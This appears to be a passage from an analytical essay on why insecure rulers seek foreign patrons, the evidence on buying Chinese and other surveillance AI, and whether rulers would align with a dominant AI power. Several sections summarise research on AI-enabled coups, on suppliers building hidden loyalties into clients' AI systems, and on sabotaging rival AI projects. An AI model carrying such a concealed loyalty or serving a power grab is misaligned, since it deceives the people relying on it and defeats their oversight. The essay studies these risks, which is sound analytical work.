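Sudan shows how dangerous rival forces can become, although neither foreign patron there was China or the United States. Omar al-Bashir built up the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces partly to protect himself from the army. Their commander joined the generals who removed him in April 2019, and the two forces went to war in April 2023. Egypt has supported the army. Many governments and researchers accuse the United Arab Emirates of arming the paramilitaries, which the Emirates denies.

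This is much less likely in Vietnam, because the Communist Party controls both the army and the police. The more immediate risk there is that secrets will leak. If Chinese and Vietnamese police share intelligence, American officers have to consider what Beijing might learn about the equipment and plans they share with the Vietnamese navy. A government can also rely so heavily on Chinese trainers and systems that it cannot easily police its own territory without them, as Goïta now relies on Russian escorts for his fuel.

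### If a patron demanded a choice

Greitens and Kardon write that partners do not have to choose between the two powers, "at least not yet". If either power demanded exclusivity, the arrangement would end, and the ruler's choice would be a good test of omnibalancing. If the theory is right, the ruler in the example would give up the treaty and keep the guard, because he is in more danger at home than abroad. By the same reasoning, Vietnam's leaders would keep the Chinese police cooperation if they fear a colour revolution most, and Emirati rulers under Iranian fire would keep their American defence ties.

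Neither China nor the United States has much reason to make rulers choose between them while doing so would lose it partners. That could change if one of them began to offer both defence and domestic security. China would have to be willing to defend distant partners in a war, or the United States would have to be willing to protect rulers from their own people, as it has done to some extent for Delcy Rodríguez in Venezuela.

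Demand for Chinese help could also weaken if American aims changed. Authoritarian rulers would have less need of a partner against colour revolutions if they believed that Washington no longer cared how they governed. The Trump administration has played down human rights, but it has also seized a head of state. Zachary Abuza of the National War College in Washington told the Associated Press that the Vietnamese would find this combination confusing.

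The arrangement could also break down without a demand from anyone. If Chinese ships killed Vietnamese sailors in the South China Sea, the party might face angry nationalist crowds at home. The intelligence its police share with Beijing to protect the party from unrest would then give people a reason to protest.

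## Do insecure rulers buy foreign surveillance AI, and does it protect them?

As well as getting police training from abroad, an insecure ruler can buy foreign *surveillance AI*, which identifies, tracks or assesses people. A typical product is the "Safe City" system, in which software checks faces and number plates from street cameras against police lists and alerts a command centre. According to *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025), the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei had installed such systems in 700 cities across more than 100 countries by 2019.

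If omnibalancing is right, rulers who fear enemies at home should want foreign surveillance AI more than secure governments do, and most of all after a scare. There is fairly good evidence on who buys it, but much weaker evidence on whether it keeps anyone in power.

### Who buys from China?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete data on this trade. The economists started from 1,300 references behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, then searched company websites and press coverage, including those of 2,878 firms in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies 215.

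The definition is broad. The deals include a Huawei Safe City in Laos, but also an Israeli company's tools for catching drug smugglers in Brazil and security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao. Sales to private firms count too, but secret deals are missing.

Beraja and colleagues compared each country's purchases of surveillance AI with its purchases of other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics products, because rich democracies buy more of every kind of advanced technology. They also adjusted for each country's wealth and its distance from the seller. On this measure, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 42 points, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.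 None of the other technologies that China exports showed this pattern.

For American exports the estimate is −1.5 points, with an interval from about −17 to 14, so American companies did not noticeably favour either kind of government. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) began restricting their sales in 2018, which could have reduced sales to dictators, but the difference between American and Chinese sales predates those restrictions. In deals from before 2018, American sales leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points, while Chinese sales leaned the other way by 17.

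Beraja and colleagues have revised their paper since 2023, but the main estimates have not changed. In the introduction to a January 2023 version, they counted 201 Chinese and 128 American deals, but in the data section they counted 250 and 215. In the September version, they claimed only that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. In the 2025 version, they add that these governments are more likely to buy it from any country, by about 3 percentage points relative to other technologies. This is evidence of demand, whereas a pattern found only in Chinese sales could reflect Chinese policy. The 3-point estimate can't be compared directly with the 22 points because it averages over all pairs of countries, most of which trade no surveillance AI.

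### Do purchases follow unrest?

To study timing, Beraja and colleagues compared each country with itself in other years. They measured unrest with a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year, depending on what else the model included. This is a big increase, because the average country in this group made 2.2 such deals in fourteen years, so its chance of making one in an ordinary year was at most about 16%.

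However, the estimates are imprecise. The lower one falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the higher one just passes it.

The comparisons make the result more convincing. Unrest did not increase these countries' purchases of American surveillance AI or of other advanced Chinese goods. It did increase their purchases of Chinese weapons, but not Chinese investment in construction. So they seem to have wanted means of coercion in particular, as omnibalancing predicts, rather than more Chinese business of every kind. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest.

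But the increase appears only in the year of the unrest, not in the two years that follow. Annual data can't show whether the unrest or the increase came first within that year, and a contract for a citywide system may take many months to negotiate. The unrest measure also counts demands and expressions of disapproval alongside riots and killings, so a country can score highly without anyone threatening its ruler.

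Carter and Carter looked at coups separately, using 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Countries that had a coup attempt in the previous year were no more likely to receive a project, and neither were autocracies once the analysis allowed for other differences. Large populations, low incomes and existing Chinese aid did predict projects. Most of the money went on communications equipment, which any poor country might want, so this is a weaker test of the demand for surveillance. Still, rulers may well be buying these systems because they fear mass protests more than military coups.

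### Does alignment come before the purchase?

Buying cameras from a Chinese company is not the same as taking China for a patron. Edward Goldring and Sheena Chestnut Greitens provide the best evidence that the two are connected. In a working paper that Greitens (2025) described in *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, her testimony to a US congressional commission, they found that the strongest predictor of which countries have received Chinese surveillance technology is whether they have a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. (China, like Vietnam, ranks its diplomatic relationships.)

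This seems to conflict with the economists' results, but the two teams asked different questions. In the September 2023 version, Beraja and colleagues reported that neither political alignment with China, measured by votes at the United Nations, nor Chinese aid explained why autocracies bought more. China has partnerships with many democracies, so partnership could largely decide which countries receive the technology without being the reason autocracies receive more of it. UN votes are also a poor guide to how closely two governments' police forces work together.

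If the link with partnership is real, it could have arisen in several ways:

- Alignment could lead to purchases, because Chinese state banks lend money for the equipment and officials trust a friendly supplier.
- Purchases could lead to alignment, because the buyer comes to depend on the supplier's engineers and software.
- Fear of domestic enemies could lead to both, which is what omnibalancing would predict.

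Two of China's early customers show how hard it is to tell whether a government aligned with China before or after buying its technology. North Korea had been China's treaty ally since 1961 when Huawei helped build its mobile phone network in 2008, so the alignment came first. Iran became a comprehensive strategic partner only in 2016, and American prosecutors allege that Huawei had already installed equipment there that the government used to identify and detain protesters in 2009. But Iran and China had worked together for decades before 2016, so the purchase may not have come before the alignment.

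Researchers could make progress by comparing when many countries signed their first contracts with when they formed new partnerships. They would also have to separate fear of rivals from fear of crime as motives for buying. In *Assessing the Global Impact of Chinese Surveillance Technology*, Greitens reports that countries are more likely to adopt the technology if they have high crime or are strategically important to China. She treats its effect on a buyer's alignment as an open question.

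### American, Israeli and European suppliers

Rulers can also buy much of this technology without going to China. In the 2025 data, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 surveillance AI deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. Nearly two-thirds were with companies from other countries. Chinese companies made the most smart city deals, with 158, followed by German companies with 124. According to The Japan Times (2019), the Carnegie count included more than 60 countries with Chinese technology, 14 with technology from the Japanese company NEC and 11 with technology from IBM.

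Democracies are the main source of software for breaking into phones. War on the Rocks cites a 2016 count by the campaign group Privacy International, which found 528 companies selling intrusion tools, and says China is not a major exporter by comparison. The best-known product, Pegasus, is made by the Israeli company NSO. Israel's defence ministry must license exports of Pegasus, so Israeli foreign policy partly determines which rulers can buy it.

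Rulers who can buy protection from competing sellers have less need to align with a foreign government. In David's account, a ruler who wanted help against a coup needed a government willing to provide it. A ruler today could buy cameras from Germany, phone-hacking software from Israel and censorship equipment from China without aligning with any of those countries. Evidence that insecure rulers buy surveillance AI therefore supports David's premise, that domestic fears shape what rulers want from abroad, more than it supports his conclusion about how they choose a patron.

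### Fewer protests in Chinese cities

The clearest evidence that surveillance AI reduces unrest comes from inside China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) studied local governments' purchases of facial recognition. After unrest, local police bought more of it and more high-resolution cameras. Agencies with no role in public security did not, so the unrest had not caused a general increase in AI purchases.

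It was harder to tell whether the purchases helped, because police who expect protests buy more of the technology, much as endangered rulers are more likely to seek patrons. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects how much people protest but is outside police control. They tested whether weather that normally encourages protest had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought facial recognition.

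Suppose, with invented figures, that such weather raises the chance of a protest from 10% to 14% where the police have little AI, but only from 10% to 12% where they have a lot. The AI would have prevented half of the extra protests. The researchers found a difference in this direction for police AI, but none for AI that other agencies had bought. Police forces that acquired more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and more of those they hired were for skilled desk jobs.

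The contracts also strengthened the industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that total software output rose by 48.6% at firms that won government surveillance contracts, and Beraja and colleagues found that these firms became more likely to export. A government that buys surveillance AI because it fears protest can therefore help produce the systems that other governments buy.

China is unusually well suited to surveillance AI. Its police have been building linked identity databases since 1998, and by 2017 the authorities had 176 million cameras and a database with the face of every adult citizen. In a country with poor identity records, the police may have a clear image of a protester's face and still be unable to identify them. Even with a name, they still have to find and arrest the protester.

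Chinese local officials also did not face overthrow. They had to contain protests in one city, with a strong party and a loyal national police force behind them. A weak ruler mostly fears protests that spread to other cities and split the army, and the study could not observe such protests. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

### What happens in weaker states?

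In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter tested whether Huawei projects increase repression in the countries that receive them. For each recipient country, they used data from countries without Huawei projects to estimate what would have happened without one. In autocracies, the projects led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online filtering and punishment of people for what they wrote online. The projects had none of these effects in democracies, which Carter and Carter attribute to courts, legislatures, journalists and civic groups that can restrain the government. An earlier version of the paper covered only Africa, where autocracies had received 81% of Huawei's transfers.

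Weak governments sometimes struggle to use what they buy, but the supplier may help. In 2018 Ugandan security officials wanted to read the messages of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become President Yoweri Museveni's main challenger. According to press investigations that Carter and Carter cite, Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police helped them intercept his encrypted messages and track his location. Huawei has denied this. Museveni's government ordered a $126 million facial recognition system from the company in 2019, and he won re-election in 2021.

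A ruler can repress more people without becoming any safer. Beraja and colleagues offer one rough test of safety. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-average amount of Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few cases, a gap at least this large would appear by chance nearly one time in five even if the purchases made no difference. The test also measures whether a country became a consolidated democracy, not whether its ruler kept power, so a country where a general overthrew and replaced a dictator would count as unchanged.

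Election quality also declined in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. But the decline was about as large where the AI came from the United States, though that estimate is less certain. It seems more likely that rulers who had already decided to tighten their control bought the AI as one of several steps than that the technology caused the decline in both cases. Beraja and colleagues also lean towards this explanation.

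### Protests, rebellions and coups

Surveillance AI should work best against street protests. Suppose 5,000 people demonstrate and the police can arrest 100 of them on the day, so each protester runs a 2% risk of arrest. If cameras let the police identify 2,000 of them later, the risk could rise to 40%, and many people would stay at home next time. The police can also act before a protest, which Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) call anticipatory repression in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They argue that AI makes this easier by cutting the cost and labour of watching people. One of the six systems they examine is Sfera, the facial recognition network in the Moscow metro, which police have used to detain people on their way to demonstrations.

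The advantage shrinks as the crowd grows. If 500,000 people turn out, the same cameras might identify 200,000 of them, but few governments could arrest that many. The ruler's safety then depends on whether soldiers and police will use force.

Armed rebels are harder to watch because they mostly operate where there are few cameras and poor phone coverage. Surveillance can still expose their supporters in towns, such as recruiters, financiers and bomb-makers. Phone intercepts and drone footage can also help an army find fighters in the countryside, but the army still has to fight them. Better cameras in Bamako would not have protected the fuel tankers that JNIM destroyed on roads to the city.

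Coup plotters are the hardest to catch because they can talk in person and, as officers, have ordinary reasons to meet. Suppose ten officers in a corps of 10,000 are plotting, and software flags 90% of plotters and 1% of everyone else. It would flag nine plotters and about 100 loyal officers, so about one suspect in twelve would be guilty. Arresting them all might provoke a coup.

The plotters may also control the system or capture it. In December 2020 the authorities in Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar, launched a Safe City network of 335 cameras that used Huawei technology. On 1 February 2021 the army overthrew the civilian government and took over the cameras.

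How much this weakness matters depends on what usually removes rulers. Carter and Carter report that coups and assassinations accounted for 70% of autocrats' exits between 1960 and 1989, but only 25% between 1990 and 2021. Elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure accounted for 68% in the later period. So surveillance AI seems to address the more common threat today, although it can do little about term limits. Coups also remain a danger, and several African armies have seized power since 2020.

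### If AI replaced informers, analysts or soldiers

The Soviet method of preventing coups, which Casey credits with protecting Moscow's clients, needed informers throughout the army. Software that read officers' messages and tracked their phones could replace some of these informers. It would miss conversations held away from any device, which an informer could report if he didn't lie or join the plot. But if a group of officers all left their phones at home on the same evening, that might also attract attention.

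Replacing analysts would probably matter sooner. Security services have long been able to record far more than their staff could listen to or read. AI can now transcribe, translate and summarise much of it cheaply, so a small service could watch a population that once took thousands of employees to monitor. Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) examines leaked documents from Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. It treats the leak as evidence that China may already be using AI to combine data on large populations and predict dissent. If companies sell such systems abroad, a shortage of trained analysts will protect opponents of weak governments less than it does now.

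With fewer analysts, there would also be fewer people who could warn a target or leak a file. But those who remained would know a great deal about the ruler's friends as well as his enemies, and he would have fewer others to check on them.

Soldiers are the biggest obstacle to a ruler who wants to survive by force, because they can refuse to shoot. Armed machines capable of controlling a city would fire on command, but no ruler yet has enough of them to do without soldiers. Such a force would make mass protest much less dangerous to him. It could also make a coup easier, since a plotter who seized the machines would not have to persuade thousands of soldiers to stand aside. Splitting the machines among rival guards would protect him only if different people controlled each group of machines and none of them could take over the rest.

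### Could AI make an autocrat less secure?

People who know that the government is watching them hide what they think. The ruler may then mistake calm data for support, until a small incident brings out anger that nobody had measured. Protests are dangerous to a ruler but also informative, and the technology that prevented small ones in Chinese cities may have removed some early warnings. Similarly, Carter and Carter note that internet shutdowns make it harder for people to organise but deprive the government of intelligence about them.

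A ruler who trusts the cameras may also see less need to compromise, as Boutton argues of leaders who receive military aid, and so give more people a reason to conspire. A more direct danger is that a foreign intelligence agency could break into a network that can track anyone in the capital and use it to find the ruler by following his car.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues more broadly. He expects autonomous AI to become a form of power that neither law nor the state can hold to account, and thinks the most authoritarian governments are as vulnerable to this as democracies. His argument is theoretical, though he may be right about systems that act on their own throughout a government. But the surveillance systems rulers have bought so far mostly give information to officials, who decide what to do with it. For those systems, misleading information seems a more immediate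 danger than loss of control. The evidence for that danger is also thin, since nobody has shown that surveillance AI caused a ruler to miss a threat he would otherwise have seen.

### Governments that fell between 2024 and 2026

Several governments with modern surveillance tools have fallen recently. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh had bought phone-interception equipment from a company run by a former Israeli intelligence officer. When students led mass protests in July 2024, the government shut down the internet and its forces killed hundreds of people, but the protests grew. Hasina fled to India on 5 August, as crowds marched on the capital and the army was unwilling to fire on them.

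Police under Nepal's elected prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, watched Kathmandu through Chinese-made cameras. Nepal is one of at least four countries where China has built police training facilities, according to the Strauss Center. In September 2025, Oli's government blocked the main social media platforms, which helped bring young people out to protest. Police killed 19 of them on 8 September, and Oli resigned the next day.

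In 2021, researchers identified Madagascar as a likely customer for Predator, a European-made phone spyware. Protests over water and power cuts began there in September 2025. In October, an elite army unit joined the protesters, President Andry Rajoelina fled, and a colonel took over.

Surveillance failed in these cases roughly where one would expect, when the crowds became too large to deter and, in Bangladesh and Madagascar, soldiers would not defend the ruler. Assad's soldiers hardly fought for him either. But a list of fallen governments leaves out any that the technology may have saved. Also, most of the surveillance technology these governments are known to have owned was interception equipment, spyware and ordinary cameras, so their falls are weak evidence about AI in particular.

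Venezuela is harder to count as a failure. The Chinese company ZTE helped Maduro's government build the "fatherland card", an identity card linked to records of people's voting, party membership, social media use, finances and medical history. The government appears to have used it to reward supporters and monitor opponents. Maduro survived years of protest, including the demonstrations that followed the disputed election of July 2024, when his police arrested about 2,000 people. We can't tell how much the card helped him survive. An American raid removed him in January 2026, which a system for monitoring Venezuelans could not have prevented.

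## Would insecure rulers accept protection from a dominant AI power?

A *dominant AI power* would be a state whose lead in AI gave it a big military, economic and intelligence advantage over all others. No such state exists yet, so any prediction of how insecure rulers would respond to one is an extrapolation from omnibalancing. The United States has the most advanced AI companies, but Chinese companies are close enough behind that a ruler who dislikes one country's terms can often turn to the other.

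Omnibalancing theory implies that insecure rulers should accept protection from a state that could protect them from their domestic enemies much better than any other, unless they think that state is too likely to remove them itself. Nobody seems to have argued for or against this directly in print. The indirect evidence comes from rulers' dealings with earlier patrons, from suppliers that used their leverage over customers, and from the AI agreements that governments were signing in late 2026.

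### What strategists expect other states to do

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025), the best-known work on AI and the balance of power, predicts that states would resist a dominant AI power. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to a monopoly on very advanced AI would threaten the survival of its peers, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly tampering with its training data, then launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

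A dominant AI power may never emerge if states can deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two objections: sabotage could escalate into war, and better monitoring could make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving rivals able to threaten only missile strikes. One state might then pull ahead because the others were unwilling to launch them.

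Hendrycks and colleagues are in effect applying Waltz's theory to a new source of power, and David's objection to Waltz applies to them too, since a ruler may fear the strongest state less than his own army. Their argument is also mainly about superpowers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes one possible international order based on threats of sabotage, and argues that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and sabotage it. Mali's government can do neither, and Goïta has more urgent problems than which state has the best AI.

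Leaders of a superpower can be insecure too, but they would trade only so much for help. Fravel found that China compromised over frontier land but never over Taiwan, and its leaders might well see permanent inferiority in AI as more like losing Taiwan than like losing frontier land.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also groups small pariah states with terrorists as "rogue actors" and urges governments to keep advanced chips away from them. Under that policy, the great powers would deny AI to some of the rulers who most want protection, rather than compete to supply them.

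*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people, most likely heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies, could use advanced AI to seize power in their own country, even if it is an established democracy. They might make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use, or keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. A foreign supplier could use some of these methods against a client ruler. Its engineers could train his security software to serve their own government in a crisis, and he might never find out.

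### What a dominant AI power could offer

For a ruler who fears his officers, the most valuable help would be finding plots. In the earlier example of ten plotters among 10,000 officers, only about one suspect in twelve was guilty. If a better system caught the same nine plotters but wrongly flagged only one loyal officer in 10,000, about nine suspects in ten would be guilty. The ruler could arrest every suspect without turning the rest of the officer corps against him. Such accuracy may be impossible when plotters talk only in person, because even excellent AI needs some trace of the plot.

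The patron could also analyse the data that the ruler's security service collects. A Soviet-style network of informers took time to recruit, but an AI system could start work as soon as it had the data. That speed would suit a ruler who expects a coup this year.

The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power. Foreign-supplied drones around the palace would make a ruler less dependent on his soldiers. They could also respond to a coup within minutes, while France took up to two days to restore M'ba in Gabon.

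Finally, the patron could defend the ruler's phones, banks and government networks against hackers. If his opponents had a foreign backer with advanced AI, he would probably need equally advanced AI to keep them out.

### The supplier's hold over its clients

All of this help requires access that the patron could use against the ruler. A patron with a list of disloyal officers would know who was ready to replace him. It could then warn the ruler, or say nothing and let a plot go ahead. Earlier patrons could do this too if they had contacts in the army, but few knew as much about a client's government as the client's own security service did.

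Suppliers have already cut off customers who depended on their services:

- **Cloud access.** In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.
- **Intelligence.** In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, during a dispute over peace talks with Russia.
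- **Maintenance.** Afghanistan's air force relied on American contractors to keep its aircraft flying. Many aircraft could no longer fly after the contractors left in 2021, and the government fell that August.

The Israeli unit appears to have moved its data elsewhere before Microsoft acted, so the cut-off probably hurt it less than it would have hurt a customer with only one supplier. The United States resumed sharing intelligence with Ukraine after Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal, which shows that a supplier can win a concession with a short interruption. An AI system that needs regular updates, or runs on the patron's servers, would expose a ruler to the same pressure.

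Data can leak to the supplier as well. In January 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union's leadership denied the report.

Hidden loyalties also have a precedent. For decades, the American and West German intelligence agencies secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. The agencies weakened many of the machines so that they could read the messages. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that American intelligence had monitored Sadat's communications with Cairo during the Camp David peace talks of 1978, a few years after he had turned to the United States as his new patron. An AI system would be harder to inspect than a cipher machine, because even its developers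 may not be able to tell what it would do in a rare situation.

Export licences give a government power over AI hardware. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company that has American headquarters or an American parent and meets reporting requirements. The commerce secretary can add other countries. If a government tolerates evasion, Washington may also impose import restrictions or lower the country's export status.

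Licences mostly affect future supply, so a ruler who loses one can keep using the chips he has. But Hendrycks and colleagues favour chips that report their location, to prevent smuggling. A patron that can locate its clients' chips might later want to be able to switch them off.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers and that AI developers check their systems for secret loyalties. They mean this as protection against coups, but a ruler who distrusted a foreign patron could use several suppliers for the same reason.

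### Should the ruler align, hedge or resist?

The formula for a ruler's chance of staying in power covered domestic enemies and foreign states, but not the patron. Let *p* be *patron risk*, the risk that the patron brings the ruler down, either by removing him or by withdrawing help he can no longer do without. If the three risks are independent, his chance of staying in power is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)

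Suppose the ruler from the opening example can align fully with a dominant AI power, hedge by taking some of its help while keeping other suppliers, or resist it. If he resists, the dominant power is not his patron, so any danger from it counts as part of the foreign risk, *f*. All the numbers are invented.

| Choice | *d* | *f* | *p* | Chance of staying in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79 |
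| Hedge | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.82 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 0.75 |
| Resist | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.63 |

Aligning carries the highest patron risk, but it is still the best choice here because it cuts domestic risk so much. With everything else held constant, hedging becomes better than aligning once the aligned ruler's patron risk passes about 0.15, and resisting becomes better than aligning only at about 0.29. So a ruler could believe his patron had a one in four chance of bringing him down and still prefer aligning to facing his own officers alone.

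A patron that is more dangerous to aligned rulers would probably be more dangerous to hedging ones too. If the hedging ruler's patron risk stays at two-fifths of the aligned ruler's, as in the table, hedging becomes the better choice when the aligned ruler's patron risk reaches about 0.18 instead of 0.15.

A secure ruler with the same foreign and patron risks as before might face a domestic risk of 0.01 if he aligns and 0.03 if he resists. He has about a 0.87 chance of staying in power either way, so he is nearly indifferent between the two. If hedging gives him a domestic risk of 0.02, it is his best choice, with about a 0.89 chance of staying in power. Omnibalancing therefore predicts that insecure rulers will be more willing than secure ones to align fully with a dominant AI power. If both were equally willing, that would count against the theory.

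However, the example assumes the patron is equally dangerous to both rulers. The patron may be more dangerous to the insecure one, because his many enemies give it more possible replacements. If the insecure ruler's risk from the patron were 0.20, aligning would give him only about 0.71 and he should hedge. The risks are also unlikely to be independent. A patron's easiest way to remove a ruler might be to stop warning him about plots by his colonels, because his fall would then look like an ordinary coup.

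The ruler also has to guess *p*, perhaps with very little information. He can count disaffected regiments, but he can't detect hidden loyalties in software he didn't write. He may ignore a real danger, or refuse useful help because he suspects a backdoor that doesn't exist.

A dominant power could also make refusal more dangerous by threatening rulers who kept their distance. If this tripled the foreign risk to 0.15 for hedging and 0.30 for resisting, their chances would fall to about 0.67 and 0.49, and aligning would be the best choice until *p* passed about 0.24. Some of the rulers who aligned would be giving in to a threat, as Delcy Rodríguez did in January 2026, so not all of them should count as evidence for omnibalancing.

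### Would weaker AI be enough?

A ruler may not need the best AI in the world to control his own country. Suppose 10 million people each spend ten minutes a day on phone calls, which makes about 1.7 million hours of speech a day. If one chip can transcribe 200 hours of speech in an hour, about 350 chips could transcribe all of it. Searching and summarising the transcripts would take more chips, but still only a tiny fraction of the 300,000 that Washington has agreed to let Qatar import.

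The software is easy to get. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of these models. Nobody else can switch off a copy that runs on the ruler's own servers. If those servers are not connected to the internet, software with a hidden loyalty would have trouble sending information out, but it might still ignore certain names or give bad advice.

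Suppose such models cut the hedging ruler's domestic risk in the example from 0.18 to 0.12. His chance of staying in power rises to about 0.80, slightly better than if he aligned. A resisting ruler who cut his domestic risk from 0.30 to 0.12 would also do about as well as an aligned one, at 0.79. So the case for accepting a dominant patron depends on how much better its AI protects rulers. A state could be far ahead in scientific research or weapons design but offer only slightly better police software.

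But weaker AI may stop being enough if the ruler's opponents have better AI. A foreign state could help them hide their messages, forge orders from the palace or break into the surveillance network. The opponents might also use open-weight models to plan. An old model may be good enough for ordinary policing, where it only has to work on people who take few precautions, but it probably won't be in a contest with a dominant AI power.

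Drones and other automated forces are also harder to copy than software. A ruler can download a model overnight, but he needs factories or a foreign seller to replace lost machines. A dominant power might therefore keep a bigger advantage over other suppliers in physically protecting a ruler than in monitoring phone calls.

### Would the patron attach conditions?

The dominant power might refuse to help a ruler watch or attack his own people, because of its laws, its public opinion or the rules of the companies that make the AI. It might offer hospitals, schools and air defence instead. Aligning would then hardly reduce the ruler's domestic risk. If that risk were 0.25 and the other numbers were unchanged, aligning would give him about 0.66, well below what hedging would give him. Aligning is the better choice only if it brings his domestic risk below about 0.15.

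A democratic patron might also ask for elections or the release of prisoners. If no rival could offer comparable protection, the ruler might accept conditions he would otherwise refuse, as Moi did in Kenya.

AI could make it harder for rulers to promise reforms and then not carry them out, as Karimov did. A patron whose AI systems handled police files and election rolls could check whether a ruler had kept his promises, without waiting for journalists to find out. Rulers who planned to cheat would therefore have another reason to keep such a patron out of their ministries.

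An authoritarian patron would presumably ask for less reform than a democratic one, but it might want more control. It could demand a say in senior appointments or put its own technicians in the security service, as the Soviet Union did with its advisers. Neither kind of patron is obviously safer for the ruler. Washington supported the coup that removed Diem, and Soviet troops killed Amin.

### When the patron stops needing clients

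Patrons have usually wanted something from their clients, such as bases, votes at the United Nations, raw materials or a refusal to help a rival. These needs gave rulers some assurance that protection would last. A dominant AI power might still want minerals, electricity and sites for data centres, but it might need fewer allied soldiers, and fewer foreign bases if it had long-range automated weapons. If it had no serious rival, it would also not have to worry that a neglected client would change sides.

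A dominant AI power would then be in much the same position as Dunning's Western donors after the Soviet collapse, but with every client at once. It could change the terms of its protection after a ruler depended on it.

Suppose the ruler faces two periods of a few years each. In the first, the risks are those in the table. In the second, the patron needs clients less, and the aligned ruler's patron risk rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while the other numbers stay the same. A ruler who aligns in both periods has about a 0.49 chance of surviving them, compared with about 0.56 if he hedges in both. Aligning first and hedging later gives him the best chance, about 0.59, but only if he can still leave the patron after the first period. He may not be able to if he has handed over his data and dismissed his analysts, so a far-sighted ruler should hedge from the start even though aligning is safer at first.

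Insecure rulers often cannot plan for the long term. A ruler whose officers may arrest him this winter has little reason to worry about what his patron will want in ten years. Omnibalancing theory suggests that many rulers will accept a dangerous dependence for this reason, as Goïta seems to have done with Russia.

The patron could make its promise more credible by handing over software and machines that work without its permission, paying for several years of help in advance, or putting valuable assets, such as data centres, in the client's country, where it would lose them if a coup brought disorder. Each option has drawbacks. Independent machines could end up with the ruler's successor or a rival power, and data centres give the patron a reason to want order but not to keep this particular ruler in office. Akayev, Karimov's neighbour in Kyrgyzstan, was overthrown even though he hosted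 an American air base.

A reputation for loyalty could also help, since a patron that abandons one ruler frightens the others. Saudi leaders were angry in 2011 when the United States urged Mubarak to give up power during mass protests. But a patron has less to lose from a bad reputation if its clients have no other patron to turn to.

### The Gulf's AI agreements

The AI chip agreements between Washington and the Gulf monarchies are the closest existing case. On 10 July 2026 the United States loosened its export controls on the United Arab Emirates. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Emirati government and approved companies, including the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, no longer need licences for advanced chips. The Emirates is also the first Arab country to join A:5, Washington's group of most trusted export partners, according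 to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

Qatar's agreement came on 23 November. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) puts the limit at 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for the national AI company, QAI, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The agreement sets rules on physical and remote access and requires checks on customers. American officials will monitor compliance. Eight days earlier, the Emirates and Qatar had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with the United States, Israel and other partners, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026).

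These monarchs fear domestic opponents and are aligning more closely with the leading AI power. Omnibalancing would predict this, but other explanations fit the details better.

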